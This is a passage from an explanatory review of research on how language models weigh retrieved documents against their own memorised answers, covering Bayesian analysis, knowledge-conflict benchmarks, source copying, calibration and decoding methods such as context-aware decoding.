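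Uncertain evidence is less of a problem, because the system learns for certain that a page makes a claim, and the likelihood ratio allows for the chance that the claim is false. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to evidence that comes directly as likelihood ratios. But *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes another exception, in which learning something changes what an act is worth. For example, a plot summary that reveals the villain spoils a crime novel. This exception rarely matters for factual questions, because reading a page doesn't change which answer is correct.

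Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly, and this is the most serious condition for language models. Neth examines it in *Rational Aversion to Information*. An agent that doubts it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant evidence. An engineer who knows that a model accepts plausible falsehoods, and can't fix this, may therefore be right to turn search off for some questions. But the reason would be a defect in the model, and it would no longer apply if the defect were fixed.

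### Pages the model has already read

Multiplying the prior by a likelihood ratio is correct only if the prior doesn't already include the report. Suppose a model's 0.8 for A came from a page in its training data, and the search then fetches that same page. Treating the page as a new report from a 70% source would raise A to 0.99. But the 0.8 already accounts for the page's support for A, and fetching the page again would return the same text whether or not A is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and A should stay at 0.8.

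Real models remember their training documents imperfectly, so rereading them can still help. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and let them retrieve either new documents or documents from their training data. For models with at least 728 million parameters, the familiar documents gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that new ones gave, measured by the probability of the correct answer. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, also found large gains from retrieving a model's own training data. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, most of the gain remained after they filtered out documents that overlapped with the questions.

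Most of the benefit in these experiments came from better access to old information, which fits the Bayesian point. A familiar page that agrees with memory adds almost no confirmation, but one that disagrees may show that the model has garbled what it read. The model may also have read both the page and better sources, and rightly followed the better sources instead. A system that can't tell these cases apart should give the page some weight, but less than a new and independent source.

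Retrieved pages that copy one another cause the same double counting. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared owners and syndication. The study then gave models false claims about invented people, so that memory could not help, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. When three reprints contradicted a fact the models were likely to know, phi4 accepted only 24% of the false claims, so its prior still had a strong effect. But it also accepted only 20% of genuine updates to known facts, so it was not separating true claims from false ones.

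Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims about invented people after three reprints, but none when a note explained that the reprints all came from one wire story. The note had little effect on the two smaller models. Tracking where pages come from can therefore help some models a great deal, but will make little difference to others.

Counting each source once can also be wrong. Three articles by one reporter share some errors but not all, so they are worth more than one article and less than three. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems where the exact value of the evidence is known. Each source made three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. When the three agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were independent, 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 1 if they were copies.

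The models in this test included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the prompt stated every reliability and correlation. In all 744 problems with independent errors, both models followed an instruction to count each source once, and their answers got worse. The loss was almost exactly the error built into the instruction, so their answers without the instruction must have been very close to the correct posterior. Strong recent models can evidently do this arithmetic when they have the numbers. In ordinary retrieval, nobody supplies these numbers, and the model has to provide one of them from its own memory.

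### How models weigh a supplied answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when their own answer is the prior. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in eight domains from arithmetic to genetics. For each problem, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various answers on its own. They then supplied a candidate answer, as a tool's output or in a user's message, and recorded how those probabilities changed. In separate trials, they asked the model to judge whether the candidate was correct.

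In one problem, the model has to compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator returns 137. The last digit is right, so checking only that digit won't catch the error. The model has to recompute the sum, accept the calculator's answer or keep its own.

Kawada and Kellis describe the outcome with the law

$$p(y \mid e) \;\propto\; q(y)^{1+a}\, e^{\phi_e(y)}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before the evidence $e$, and $p(y \mid e)$ is its probability afterwards. The evidence tilt $\phi_e(y)$ is how strongly the evidence shifts probability toward the answer it proposes, and the exponent $1+a$ is the prior weight. With a prior weight of 1 and a tilt equal to the logarithm of the likelihood, the law becomes Bayes' rule. Ignoring memory means setting the prior weight to 0, and treating the source as infallible means making the tilt infinite, so both routes to override-by-default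 are extreme cases of the law.

On arithmetic, the nine models tested had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65. In the running example, a weight of 0.4 would reduce memory's odds for A over B from 40:1 to about 4.4:1 ($40^{0.4} \approx 4.4$). The 70% source's likelihood ratio of 23 would outweigh those odds, giving B a probability of 0.64 and A 0.12, whereas Bayes' rule gives B 0.32 and A 0.55. The answer would switch to B even at a weight of 0.65, because A stays ahead only at weights above about 0.85.

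The weight a model gave its own view also depended on how the candidate answer reached it. The weight ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came in a user's message and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came in a tool's output. The 0.00 was for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that in effect discarded its own view as soon as a tool reported a number. The lower range may be more relevant to retrieval, because search results usually reach a model as a tool's output. That is an extrapolation, because these trials supplied only a candidate answer, not a document with arguments.

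The law is also an approximation. In its simple form, the tilt pushes only the proposed answer, but Kawada and Kellis found that it also pushes other answers somewhat, including the correct one. They regard the law as exact for whether a model adopts the proposed answer and approximate for the rest of the distribution.

Models were especially easy to persuade of their own typical mistakes. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. This can be rational, since a Bayesian also needs less evidence for an answer that already seemed likely. But it is dangerous when the source makes the same mistakes as the model. This is the clustering problem again, except that the model's memory also favors the wrong answer.

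#### The same evidence can help or harm

Kawada and Kellis also sorted problems by how often a model solved them unaided. On problems that a model almost never solved, showing it a wrong answer close to the truth raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because a near miss narrows the search. The same kind of hint cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems that it usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on those it always solved. The comparison is between problems, so such hints can help a model on some problems and harm it on others, although the abstract describes them as helping weaker models and harming stronger ones.

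They derive how reliable a source must be before consulting it pays. Let $G$ be the model's accuracy alone, $P^+$ its accuracy after seeing a correct candidate and $P^-$ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. With a source of reliability $r$, accuracy is $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$. As long as $P^+$ is larger than $P^-$, this exceeds $G$ when

$$r > \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}$$

If a correct candidate would have raised accuracy to 95% on the problems where it fell from 76.3% to 22.4%, the source would have to be right more than 74% of the time to improve accuracy on average. On the hardest problems, this threshold was below zero for eight of the nine models, so even a source that was always nearly right but never exactly right improved their answers.

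In five models the threshold rose above 1 for some range of problems, which means that even correct candidates lowered accuracy there. By Good's theorem this can't happen to a rational agent, so it is clear evidence that the models weighed the candidates badly. According to Kawada and Kellis, Gemma-4-31B loses up to 26 points of accuracy compared with a rational agent. Even so, when the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave near misses, every model did better by always consulting it than by never consulting it. Compared with consulting the source only where it helped, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35.

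#### Rejecting an answer and then using it

The most striking result concerns logical-constraint problems, in which the model has to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding such values is hard, but checking a proposed set is easy.

When Kawada and Kellis asked the models to judge the proposals and let them write out their work, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When the models were given the same proposals while solving the problem, they adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid proposals while solving the problem, although it had rejected all of them when asked to judge.

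There are two reasons to be careful with this. The judging and solving took place in separate trials, so the model didn't have access to its own verdict when it solved the problem. The judging test with written work also contained only invalid proposals, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored perfectly. However, a separate test on individual conditions suggests that most of the models could check them, with eleven scoring 67% to 100%, where guessing gives 50%. On physics and molecular-biology problems, wherever the checking was informative, models still adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

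More reasoning helped one model. On circuit and gene-reading problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong candidates 93% of the time when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it adopted them 45% of the time in the third of cases where it reasoned least and 21% of the time in the third where it reasoned most. Most of the other models hardly used the reasoning space they had. Current leading models reason at much greater length, so they may do better, but this study didn't include them.

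Kawada and Kellis also looked for the point in the network where the supplied answer takes effect. They replaced the model's internal state at one position with the state from another run, layer by layer, and measured how much the answer changed. The answer depended on the state at the position of the supplied number in the lower layers, then on the state at the position where the model writes its answer. The shift came 79% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, at about layer 25 of 32, and 81% of the way through Qwen3-8B.

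When Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to the supplied number in Llama's later layers, the model moved back towards the answer it would have given alone. Supplying the number had also raised that number's score about nine times as much as it lowered the correct answer's score. The model's own answer therefore seems to persist until late in the computation, where the supplied one outweighs it. The main experiment used only 108 problems, which they selected because the model's behaviour on them varied, so the exact depth is less certain than the general pattern.

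### Whether a model's confidence can serve as the prior

Bayes' rule needs a probability that what the model remembers is correct, and the model's own confidence may be too badly calibrated to supply it. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored them by the squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

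Another difficulty is that equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models the rate at which an event occurs, then showed them new observations. Under one wording of the question, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations. Under another wording with the same correct answer, no amount of evidence changed the models' estimate.

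This is a strong objection to putting stated confidence straight into the formula, but a much weaker defence of override-by-default, which also depends on memory always being less reliable than the text. Choosing between A and B also doesn't require an exact probability. In the running example with the 70% source, the model should keep A whether the model's true reliability is 75% or 99%. An error in the prior changes the choice only if it moves the prior across the tipping point.

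Even a badly overconfident model's confidence can be used to decide when to follow a source, as long as the model is right more often when its confidence is higher. Suppose its confidence is 99% on half of its answers and 90% on the other half, but only 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are correct. Now add a source that is right 75% of the time in both halves. Always following the source gives 75% accuracy, and always using the model's own answer gives 70%. Using the model's answer when its confidence is 99% and the source when it is 90% gives 82.5%. An engineer can set the cutoff by measuring accuracy at each confidence level on questions with known answers.

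The signal doesn't have to be very accurate either. In the earlier 100-question example, a selector beats override-by-default if it keeps correct memories more than 1.4 times (18/13) as often as wrong ones. Several signals might meet that threshold. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that models can often distinguish questions they will probably get right from those where they are uncertain, although they are frequently overconfident. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes another candidate, asking the same question several times, because correct answers tend to recur while wrong ones vary.

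Agreement between repeated answers fails on misconceptions, however, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the arithmetic trials, the most common wrong answer had more support than the correct one in 77% to 96% of cases on problems that models solved only some of the time. Any cutoff therefore needs testing on questions like those the system will face, including ones with popular wrong answers. It also needs retesting when the source changes, because a cutoff that suits an edited encyclopedia would give far too much weight to a site like WKNA49.

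## How often retrieved text spoils or repairs an answer

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether language models follow retrieved text or what they learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often ignored a passage that contradicted what they had learned. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models followed such a passage almost every time. Neither study directly measured how often retrieved text makes answers worse or better. Later studies did, and how to interpret their results depends partly on why the two earlier studies disagreed.

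Longpre and colleagues took questions whose passages contained the answer and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. They gave these passages to T5, an early Google language model they had trained to answer from one retrieved passage, and counted only the questions it had got right with the original text. A version trained on questions people had typed into Google kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, while one trained on questions about news articles kept it up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more than smaller ones.

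The study counts these kept answers as errors, but Saint Peter is the right answer, so the model had avoided a harmful override.

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the experiment in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* with a reader that takes up to 100 passages at once. When they swapped the name in every passage that mentioned it, the reader kept the original answer only 2.4% of the time.

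Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names produced text too clumsy to be convincing. They asked eight models for an answer and some supporting background, and kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer when shown that background again. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage calls Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites an official government website. When shown two such passages and none supporting its original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%.

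The results were very different when the models also saw a passage supporting their remembered answer. With one supporting and one contradicting passage, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 did so 65.4% of the time. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B chose its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

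### Can one framework explain the disagreement?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these researchers were studying different situations:

- If a model sees one document and nothing brings up its own answer, the quality of the document decides.
- If something also supports the model's own answer, such as another passage or an earlier turn of the conversation, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact.
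- If the instructions say which source to use, the instructions decide.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata put a false one-sentence claim before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers. In one condition the claim came alone, and in another it came after the model had already answered the question in the conversation. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the model was told to ignore the document and use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the false claim.

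| Model | Claim alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Once a model had committed to an answer, it was also more likely to switch to the false claim if it knew the fact less well. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed.

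The last column makes the first less alarming, because GPT-5.5 could still recall its own answer with the false claim in the prompt and nearly always gave it when asked to. A model can reasonably treat a bare sentence before a question, with no hint that it may be wrong, as something the user wants it to assume. But search assistants often receive pages in much the same way, so the model's default behavior still matters. GPT-5.5 could also correctly answer only 62% of the questions on its own, and on the rest the false claim usually replaced one wrong answer with another. The harm shows up in a variant where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message, and GPT-5.5 abandoned 98.2% of its correct answers.

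The framework explains the older studies less well. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between Longpre and Xie to the fluency of the passages, but acknowledges not having tested this directly. Xie and colleagues had tested it by giving the same models both kinds of passage, and the models kept to their memory much more with the name-swapped ones. That supports the explanation, but the name-swapped passages can differ in more than fluency. In the study's example, a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. It reads badly, and it also contains evidence for the old answer, which the same study found to be very effective in its own right.

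Clumsy text can't be the whole explanation anyway, because Chen and colleagues also used swapped names and their reader rarely kept its old answer. Jeripity Venkata puts this down to the sheer number of passages. The original experiment included a check on that, since Chen and colleagues varied the number of passages separately in training and at the moment of answering:

| Passages per question in training | Passages when answering | Kept the original answer | Gave the swapped-in name |
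|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% |

The reader trained on 100 passages relied on memory least when it had only one passage to read, so the volume of evidence did not suppress its memory. Training is a better explanation, because a single retrieved passage contained the answer to only 48.5% of the questions, while a set of 100 contained it for 88.7%. A reader whose training passage often lacks the answer has to learn to answer from memory, and it apparently continues to do so after training. On a second set of questions, from trivia quizzes, extra passages at answer time reduced reliance on memory somewhat, but the change in training again had the larger effect.

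The early evidence that models favor memorized answers over retrieved text was also weaker than a later account suggests. Jeripity Venkata writes that the 2021 models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' summary of the same study, 47% of answers followed the altered passage, and only 17% repeated the original answer. The remaining 36% matched neither, so the altered passages led the model to some third answer about twice as often as it repeated the original.

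The framework remains useful mainly for its practical advice to compare experiments only when their instructions and competing evidence are similar. Its best-supported claim is that instructions affect how models behave, which agrees with the large differences between tasks in *Task Matters*. But its three situations leave out how developers trained the models, which can make two models behave very differently even when given identical prompts.

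### Measuring both errors on the same questions

Most of these experiments used only false passages, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring them. *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, also includes questions where the document is right and the model is wrong. It has more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. One asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin, a bladder drug. Each question comes with the document it was based on, either intact or with the answer altered.

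The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. Wu and colleagues multiplied doses and other quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. A person called Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They then looked at the cases where exactly one source was right:

| Model | Only memory right: followed the text | Kept memory | Gave another answer | Only text right: followed the text | Kept memory | Gave another answer |
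|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

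Harmful overrides were far more common than failed updates in every model. GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 60.8% of the cases where it had known the right one, but held on to a wrong answer in only 4.1% of the cases where the document corrected it. (Elsewhere the paper gives rates about half as large, apparently because it divides by a larger set of cases.)

Claude Opus followed false text about half as often as GPT-4o, but accepted correct text at nearly the same rate (90.1% for Claude Opus and 90.3% for GPT-4o). Resisting false documents therefore doesn't always make a model worse at accepting true ones. The two models must have differed in how well they told true documents from false ones, and not only in how much they trusted documents in general.

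Two signals seem to have helped. Models adopted an altered value less often the further it lay from the truth. They also followed the document less when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer, though this effect varied by domain. Where it was strongest, each 10-point rise in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by about 4.5 percentage points, so even full confidence would have made only a moderate difference. A Bayesian would also use both signals, but the results suggest that models of that generation gave them too little weight.

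Adding four more documents to each question made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false answer. Their overall accuracy still fell, because they more often gave an answer that came from neither source.

#### Real documents that correct a mistake

The low rate of failed updates doesn't depend on ClashEval's particular questions. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and gave it an unaltered document containing the right answer. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and then be given a passage saying it was cholera.

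Across six sets of questions, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in an average of 1.6% of cases when given a document that contradicted it. Mixtral, a larger open model, did so in 2.2%. The highest rate in any set was 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring such documents is not a significant practical problem.

That conclusion is fair for the narrow error they counted. But the models gave the correct answer only 77% of the time, because in about 21% of cases they replaced the original wrong answer with a different wrong one. Some of these were probably reading mistakes that would have happened without any conflict. Even so, the person asking didn't get the right answer in nearly a quarter of cases, although the retrieved document contained it.

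The choice of questions also explains part of the contrast with the 2021 study. Longpre and colleagues tested answers the model had got right, while Kortukov and colleagues tested answers it had got wrong, which are more likely to be guesses. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false claim on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on 56.6% of those it had got right. Models would therefore probably have given up their wrong answers fairly easily even with less natural documents.

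When a model failed to update its answer, the answer it had learned in training often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one model was given a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner of that year's Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest. When asked who headlined, it gave the answer it had learned in training, Beyoncé. To check that the mention caused the error, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after each passage, under the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer 12.0% of the time on one set of reading exercises, compared with 0.4% without the addition.

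This matters for ordinary retrieval because a page that corrects a mistake often repeats it. For example, a notice that one drug has replaced another will name both. A test that uses short passages containing only the new fact will therefore underestimate how often models fail to update their answers.

### Newer models and misleading hints

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested more recent models on MIST, a benchmark with 800 questions from existing tests of knowledge, science and mathematics and 200 that annotators wrote from scratch. Every question appears in four versions: with no added text, with text that points to a plausible wrong answer, with matching text that points to the right answer, and with text that is on topic but doesn't help. Only the added text changes, so any difference in accuracy between versions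 comes from that text or from chance variation between answers.

Their main measure, SC2W, is the rate at which misleading text turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

$$\text{SC2W} = \frac{\text{questions right with no added text but wrong with misleading text}}{\text{questions right with no added text}}$$

GPT-5.5 answered 960 of the 1,000 questions correctly with no added text. Misleading text turned about 101 of those answers wrong (an SC2W of 10.5%). Unhelpful text left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 96.1%, so the loss came from the misleading content and not simply from the presence of extra text.

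SC2W measures only harmful overrides. Sun and colleagues report no matching rate for repairs, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 40 questions with no added text and on only 15 with correct text, so the correct text must have repaired at least 25 of the 40 wrong answers. The last column of the table gives minimums calculated the same way for other models.

| Model | No added text | Misleading text | Correct text | SC2W | Wrong answers repaired (at least) |
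|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 10.5% | 25 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 12.0% | 19 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 12.9% | 19 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 99.2% | 16.9% | 31 of 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 24.6% | 21 of 35 |
| Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 39.7% | 48 of 67 |

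The models that resisted misleading text best were not the best at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 has the second-lowest SC2W in the table but also the lowest minimum for repairs. These counts are too small to establish a trade-off, and the questions a strong model gets wrong are unusual. Still, GPT-5.5 may have rejected up to 15 of 40 correct hints, which a ranking by SC2W alone would not show.

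Accuracy with no added text is an even poorer guide. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by half a point on that measure, but misleading text harmed Opus 4.7 about twice as much. All of these models predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Because neighbouring versions differ so much, one generation's scores are weak evidence about the next.

#### Who makes the claim, and whether the model can check it

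The average of 10.5% for GPT-5.5 also conceals large differences between kinds of misleading text. The text might take the form of a retrieved document, a search snippet, an answer key, a forum reply or the user's own opinion:

| Form of the misleading text | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | 25.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Answer key | 18.3% | 60.9% | 46.2% |
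| Search snippet | 13.3% | 41.6% | 17.5% |
| Forum reply | 2.6% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| User's belief | 0.0% | 14.3% | 37.2% |

GPT-5.5 never gave up a correct answer because a user believed something else, but it gave up a quarter of its correct answers when the same kind of claim appeared in a retrieved document. This resembles Kawada and Kellis's finding that models keep less of their own view when a wrong answer comes from a tool than when it comes from a user. Developers have worked hard to stop models from flattering users, and this training may have made models less likely to defer to users without making them less likely to defer to documents. The small Llama model fits this pattern less well, since it gave way to users more often than to search snippets.

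Each question carried only one form of misleading text, so each row covers only about 110 questions, and the questions differ between rows. That difference could matter a lot, because the type of question also had a large effect. Misleading text overturned 26.4% of GPT-5.5's correct answers to yes-or-no questions, but only 0.7% of its correct numerical answers. A model can find the error in a hint by redoing the calculation, but it usually can't check a fact that way.

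The same pattern appears in the questions the annotators wrote themselves, which tend to include all the notes needed to work out the answer. GPT-5.5 lost 1.0% of its correct answers on these, compared with 13.0% on questions from existing tests. The higher figures are probably the better guide for questions that depend on remembered facts, such as who holds an office or what a standard dose is.

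### Real searches on medical questions

Researchers planted all the false passages discussed so far. In *CLEAR*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) instead ran real searches for medical exam questions and compared the results with answers from memory. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and tested retrieval from a fixed collection of medical texts and from the live web separately.

| Questions | Memory only | Fixed medical collection | Web search |
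|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 US licensing-exam questions) | 92.4% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| NEJM-QA (655 specialist-exam questions) | 84.1% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| PubMedQA (500 questions about research papers) | 79.4% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

Web search lowered accuracy on all three sets. The fixed collection helped only on PubMedQA, where each question comes from the abstract of one paper and the search found that abstract 55% of the time. This fits the case for retrieval, since a model is unlikely to remember one study's findings among millions but may know standard medicine better than it could learn it from a few search results.

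These are net changes, so they combine harmful overrides with repairs, but we can still calculate limits on the harmful overrides. On MedQA, o3-mini got about 1,176 questions right and 97 wrong from memory, and 155 wrong with web search. Web search must therefore have spoiled at least 58 of the correct answers, or 4.9%. It can't have spoiled more than 155, or 13.2%, which would require it to have repaired all 97 wrong answers. The same calculation for NEJM-QA gives a range of 6.9% to 25.8%.

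Both ranges lie far below the rates at which the older models in ClashEval abandoned correct answers, because ClashEval gives its rates for cases where the document is false, and most pages that a medical search returns are presumably not false. The figures for real searches may also include answers that changed by chance or because long, irrelevant text distracted the model, so they estimate how often search made answers worse rather than how often a false claim did.

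A weaker model had fewer correct answers for retrieval to spoil. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 72.2% on MedQA from memory and 73.8% with the fixed collection, and it also improved slightly on the other two sets.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called CLEAR, in which the model answers separately from memory, from the fixed collection and from the web, then compares the three answers and their evidence. If the web contradicts the other two, the system checks whether the web evidence is credible and relevant enough to override them. It also checks whether the two older sources agree because both are out of date. If the conflict remains, the system runs a new search aimed at the specific disagreement.

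With o3-mini, this procedure scored 88.3% on the three sets combined, against 87.5% for memory alone and 83.2% for web search alone. It avoided nearly all the accuracy lost to web search, but its gain over not searching was only about 21 questions out of 2,428. The gains were larger with Qwen-3.5-9B, whose score on NEJM-QA rose from 66.6% to 73.7%. Some of that improvement may have come from the search tool, which used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one answering.

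The procedure can also make answers worse. On HealthBench, where graders score open-ended health advice against criteria written by physicians, it lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's unaided answers were already good and that the extra evidence interfered with them.

### From planted errors to ordinary searches

An experiment with planted errors can show that a false passage caused a wrong answer, because the researcher changes only the passage. But the researcher also chooses how many passages are false, so the resulting error rate can't establish how often users get wrong answers. Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both warn against using their rates to estimate this.

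The everyday effect also depends on how often each source is right in real conflicts. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved text in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the text in 52.6%. At those rates, 1,000 questions would produce 192 conflicts, with memory right in about 91 and the text in about 101.

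Always following the text would then repair 101 answers and spoil 91, a net gain of 10. GPT-4o's ClashEval rates, counting every kind of wrong answer, imply about 91 repairs and 61 spoiled answers, a net gain of 30. Claude Opus's rates imply a net gain of 53. A perfect selector would make all 101 repairs and spoil no answers. These totals are rough because they combine rates from different studies.

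A better collection of documents changes the ranking. If memory were right in only 10% of the 192 conflicts, always following the text would gain about 154 answers, compared with 143 at GPT-4o's rates and 148 at Claude Opus's. Both models would lose more answers by rejecting correct documents than they would save by rejecting wrong ones. The staff handbook is such a case, so overriding memory by default works better there than either model's measured judgement.

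Tests that plant a single false passage also differ from ordinary searches, which usually return several pages on a well-known subject, most of them agreeing with each other and with what the model learned. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that even one page supporting the model's answer makes the model much more likely to keep it, so these tests probably overstate the danger on such subjects. They are more realistic for a new or obscure claim that appears on only one site, as in the DuckDuckGo case.

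Failed updates may be harder to estimate, because the tests contain few true statements that look false. In ClashEval, the implausible values are the altered ones, so a model that rejected every surprising number would do well. Kortukov and colleagues' documents are true, but most report ordinary facts. A model could pass both tests and still reject an accurate report of a president's sudden death. The model phi4 showed a similar failure in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, where it rejected most genuine updates. To measure this error properly, researchers would have to pair true reports of unlikely events with false reports that looked equally unlikely at the time.

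## Choosing between memory and evidence without retraining

Without changing a model's weights, developers can influence whether it answers from memory or from retrieved text. The system can decide whether to retrieve text at all. During generation, it can mix the token scores computed with and without the retrieved text. It can also have the model produce one answer from memory and another from the text, then choose which to keep.

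### Deciding whether to retrieve

Skipping the search saves time and keeps retrieved text from overriding a correct answer. FLARE searches only when the model becomes uncertain while generating an answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TrustMargin* with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of complex questions. FLARE averaged 37.7 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 37.3 for memory alone and 36.3 for always retrieving. It took 0.33 seconds per question, against 1.00 for always retrieving, which suggests it seldom searched. It avoided the losses from retrieval but also missed most of the gains, since always picking the better of the memory and retrieval answers would have scored about 50.

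A system that decides in advance whether to search does so without seeing the evidence. A model that is confident of an outdated fact won't search, so it will keep giving the outdated answer. Even if the model does search, it still needs a way to choose between its memory and a page that contradicts it.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) favors the supplied text over the model's memory by default, at every token. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because the models of the time often ignored supplied text. In the paper's example, a model is given text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won two.

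For each new token, the system computes the logits twice, once with the document in the input and once without it. It then combines them:

$$z_{\text{CAD}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}$$

The subtraction lowers the scores of tokens the model would have favoured without the document, and so raises the relative scores of those the document made more likely. Suppose that without the document, answer A has a logit of 2 and answer B has a logit of 0. With the document, A's logit drops to 0.5 and B's rises to 1.

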